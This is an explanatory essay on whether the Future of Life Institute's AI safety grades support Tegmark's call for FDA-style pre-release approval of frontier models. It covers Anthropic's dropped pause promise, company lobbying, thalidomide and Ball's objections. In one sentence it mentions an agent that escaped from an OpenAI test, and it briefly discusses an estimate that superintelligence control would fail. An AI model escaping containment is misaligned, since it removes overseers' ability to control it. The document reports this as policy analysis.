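The claim that AI has fewer rules than food service was true in December 2025, if it means rules designed to prevent harm. The sandwich shop needed a permit and a trained supervisor and could expect an inspector every year, while a frontier developer had no comparable duties. The claim is still true of the law in force in December 2026, but the gap is smaller. California now makes developers disclose their precautions and report accidents, but it doesn't send inspectors or set a minimum level of safety. Federal officials have shown that they can take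 a model away from customers, a power much like the Health Department's, but they have not published rules for using that power.

Tegmark was also right in December 2025 that a company needed no official approval to release a model. His contrast with New York was wrong, because the sandwich shop could also open without passing an inspection. In December 2026, still no American statute requires a developer to get approval first. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public until the administration cleared it, and the next company with a comparable model can't safely assume that it can release without clearance.

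## Do the grades show that AI needs binding safety standards?

Tegmark argues that legislation is needed because AI companies race to release better models, so a company that spends extra months on safety loses business. As a result, he says, no company has a credible plan for controlling superintelligence, as the index shows. In his view, voluntary promises cannot solve the problem, because a company that keeps them falls behind one that doesn't. Makers of drugs and aircraft have to show that a product is safe enough before they sell it, so he argues that AI companies should have to do the same.

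The grades support only the claim about control. The best grade for existential safety in July 2026 was a D+. According to the Future of Life Institute, even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher than the others only because of their research and support for outside researchers.

The evidence that promises fail comes from the panel's comments, and the letter grades can suggest the opposite. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

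### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set if-then rules, such as requiring stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

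Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. It separates the safeguards that Anthropic will adopt whatever its competitors do from those it only recommends to the whole industry. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that protecting a model from theft by a foreign government's hackers is now just a recommendation. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also now publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic could call the risk unacceptably high in such a report and still justify releasing the model.

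Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
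- Anthropic might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think the commitment was binding. One reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times.

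OpenAI's framework has a similar condition. The company can adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release, as long as it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise and its safeguards remain more protective than theirs. That version of the framework dates from April 2025, more than a year before the panel criticised this retreat in July 2026.

Stuart Russell, one of the panellists, goes further, saying on the Future of Life Institute's results page that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy does not rule out such a release, but it contains no plan for one. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision if it is based heavily on what competitors are doing.

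Anthropic's explanation is still good evidence for Tegmark's case for binding standards. The company with the highest grade in every edition says that it cannot be much more careful than its rivals. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation. But a law would not fix the problem with the tests, because a regulator would also have to decide what to do when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is.

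### Companies that already face AI laws

The grades give some reason to doubt that regulation makes companies safer. Mistral, a European company, came last and had no published safety framework, although the EU regulates AI. The three Chinese companies also face binding AI rules, and all scored below 0.9. The four companies with the highest scores are all American or American-owned.

Mistral is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models before August 2026, and FLI stopped collecting evidence in June. Mistral also did badly on safety benchmarks, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". The Chinese companies are no better a test, because China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models, according to FLI's own summary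 of Chinese law.

The index also grades companies on self-governance. Hardin explained that Chinese companies rely less on it because the state already regulates them. If so, a low grade may be a poor measure of how safe a regulated company is, and the grades can't show whether regulation works.

The same companies' actions as new legal duties approached are more informative. FLI's July 2026 report suggests that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines neared, but the dates in its grading sheets support this for only three. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had updated their frameworks that spring, while OpenAI's dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

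The clearest sign that a law made a difference is at Anthropic. It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and that document sets thresholds for hacking and harmful manipulation, which the company's voluntary policy does not. Yet Anthropic dropped its promise to pause at around the same time. A law that makes companies publish and follow a framework can lead to a more thorough document without stronger promises. It may also discourage promises that a company isn't sure it can keep, although there is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

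### What kind of law?

Someone could accept every grade and still not want an FDA for AI. A transparency law like California's is the obvious remedy where companies disclose too little. The panel also complained that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and the annual audits that Illinois will require could help. Courts can address harm to users, and one reviewer cited a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety.

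According to FLI's summary, the panel wants external verification, "a floor of practice" for all companies, and strict enforcement of the Illinois and EU laws. The panel did not ask for pre-market approval. It also wants each company to renew its promise to pause, whatever its competitors do. If Tegmark is right about competition, companies won't keep that promise.

Of the index's findings, the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence best supports requiring approval before release. A transparency law would only make companies disclose that they had no plan, and a lawsuit would come after control had been lost. But the strength of this argument depends on how likely companies are to lose control, which the grades do not measure.

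### How an FDA for AI would work

Tegmark described his proposal in the debate with Ball that Shapira hosted. If credible experts thought a system could cause serious harm, the company would have to give the regulator a quantitative case that the risks were small enough. Independent experts with no money at stake would weigh the harms against the benefits, then approve the system or tell the company to come back with a better case.

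Tegmark would have the law list outcomes that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, so it would not have to define superintelligence. Ball had objected that any definition would also ban useful systems, such as one that solves open problems in mathematics and speeds up science. Tegmark would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the government.

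Companies would choose how to meet the standard. Tegmark compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years but can design the reactor as it likes. That figure comes from regulators' guidance, not a statute. He estimated that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, and said drug companies spend far more because the first to pass the tests makes the most money.

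An approval rule that applies only at release would not cover what a company does with a model before then. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The agent that escaped from OpenAI's test was also unreleased.

The proposal would also amount to a ban on superintelligence for now. Tegmark and three MIT students calculated that a popular approach to controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. If they are right, no company could meet the safety standards. Tegmark would welcome this, since he wants a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. But it makes the proposal less moderate than the comparison with medicines suggests.

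### What happened with thalidomide

Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. He told Ball that it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide, most of them outside the United States. American officials counted 17 cases at the time, and later research has found more, but far fewer than 100,000.

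The FDA had not approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the application in 1960, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The manufacturer withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects. The FDA first approved it in 1998, for a complication of leprosy.

The true story of thalidomide supports Tegmark better than his own version does. The United States already required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and this requirement kept thalidomide off the American market while West Germany and Britain allowed its sale. Kelsey thought the data were thin and worried about reports of nerve damage, but she was not looking for birth defects at first. This fits Tegmark's view that a regulator doesn't have to predict a particular harm if the company has to demonstrate safety.

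It also shows the limits of a rule that applies only to sales. While waiting for approval, the manufacturer gave tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors in loosely supervised trials, and some mothers of affected babies got the drug that way. Congress tightened the rules for trials in 1962. An AI law would need a similar rule for models that companies use internally.

Tegmark used the example again on Democracy Now! in July 2026, this time without a number. He said regulating the industry had fixed the problem, but he overlooked the approval rule that had already protected most Americans.

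### Ball's case against pre-market approval

Ball first doubts whether anyone can define safety for a general-purpose system. Aviation regulators check specific things, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. A model that writes code, gives legal advice and does research has no comparable list of parts to check.

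Anthropic's experience with biology tests supports Ball here. Tegmark answers that a company that cannot show its product is safe should wait. He and Ball could agree that the tests are poor and still disagree about who should bear the consequences. Tegmark's rule might make the public wait years for a useful product that was safe all along, but without the rule the public bears the risk that the product is not safe.

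Ball also expects that people whose jobs or businesses are threatened by AI will use the regulator to block it. He imagined a future model, GPT-7, that does a lot of good but displaces workers. He thought all nine Supreme Court justices would say no if they voted only on whether the model would take over the world, and he wouldn't worry much about such a vote. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested groups might block the same model.

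Tegmark agreed that this could happen, which is a good reason to start with one narrow requirement. Ball doubts that a regulator's powers would stay narrow in a democracy. Tegmark's account of who signed the Statement on Superintelligence gives that doubt some support, because he says some signatories feared losing control of AI, while others feared mass dependence on handouts or an affront to human dignity.

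Early rules can also lock in mistakes. Ball's example is the FDA itself, whose trials measure average effects across many patients. He argued that such trials are poorly suited to treatments tailored to one person's cancer, and that the people who run them have an interest in keeping the system. AI rules written before anyone has much experience could be just as hard to change. He also fears that licensing would give a small elite control of powerful AI.

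Tegmark's reply that one mistake could be too many applies only to superintelligence. For most AI, including self-driving cars and software that predicts protein shapes, he accepts learning from mistakes. His reply is good if superintelligence is as dangerous as he thinks, but it doesn't make the risk easier to measure. Ball suspects that a company would hold back a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known what it would do.

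An American law would also leave competition between countries in place. Ball sees a large downside to slowing down when others do not. Tegmark answers that the Chinese government would never let a company build something that could overthrow it, and points to China's rules on AI companions and on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules are weak evidence for his claim because they don't address losing control of AI, though he may be right about the government's interests.

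### What companies want now

Many people at the leading companies now accept Tegmark's point about competition. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from acting alone to slow the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace.

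The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause. It also does not call for approval before release. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

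By then OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, in a June 8 plan by Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic had endorsed the same option, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each offer depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of the three companies promised to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause or who would decide. Tegmark's approval rule would bind an American company even if its rivals abroad continued development.

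In 2025, Tegmark accused companies of lobbying against binding standards. FLI's evidence, which runs to June 2026, supports the accusation against some companies but not others. The table includes SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Company | Record on AI safety laws | Does the charge hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315; gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards | No |
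| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; endorsed SB 315 | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed SB 1047; trade groups representing Google opposed SB 53 and SB 315 | Yes |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; trade groups with ties to Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported SB 1047; no public position on later state bills | No evidence |
| Mistral | Chief executive calls the EU's AI Act far from ideal but workable | No evidence |
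| Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | Helped draft Chinese technical standards | No evidence |
| Z.ai | No record | No evidence |

OpenAI is the hardest to classify. Brockman co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules on pre-release safety testing and liability. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. FLI's report lists OpenAI as opposing SB 53 in its results chapter but records no public stance on the bill in its evidence sheet. The sheet does mention a letter in which OpenAI urged California to align its rules with federal and global ones.

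Even the companies that support legislation have not gone as far as Tegmark, because neither SB 53 nor SB 315 requires approval before release.

### What politicians want now

The lead lawmakers behind the three state laws do not think those laws are enough. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they urged companies to slow down together and said coordination was probably the only mechanism "capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

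In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast in July 2026, President Trump said that he was looking at controls on AI but did not want to restrict companies so much that the United States came second to China. He added that China has "virtually no controls", which is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese law lists binding rules that require security assessments before a company deploys a system, with fines of up to 5% of turnover.
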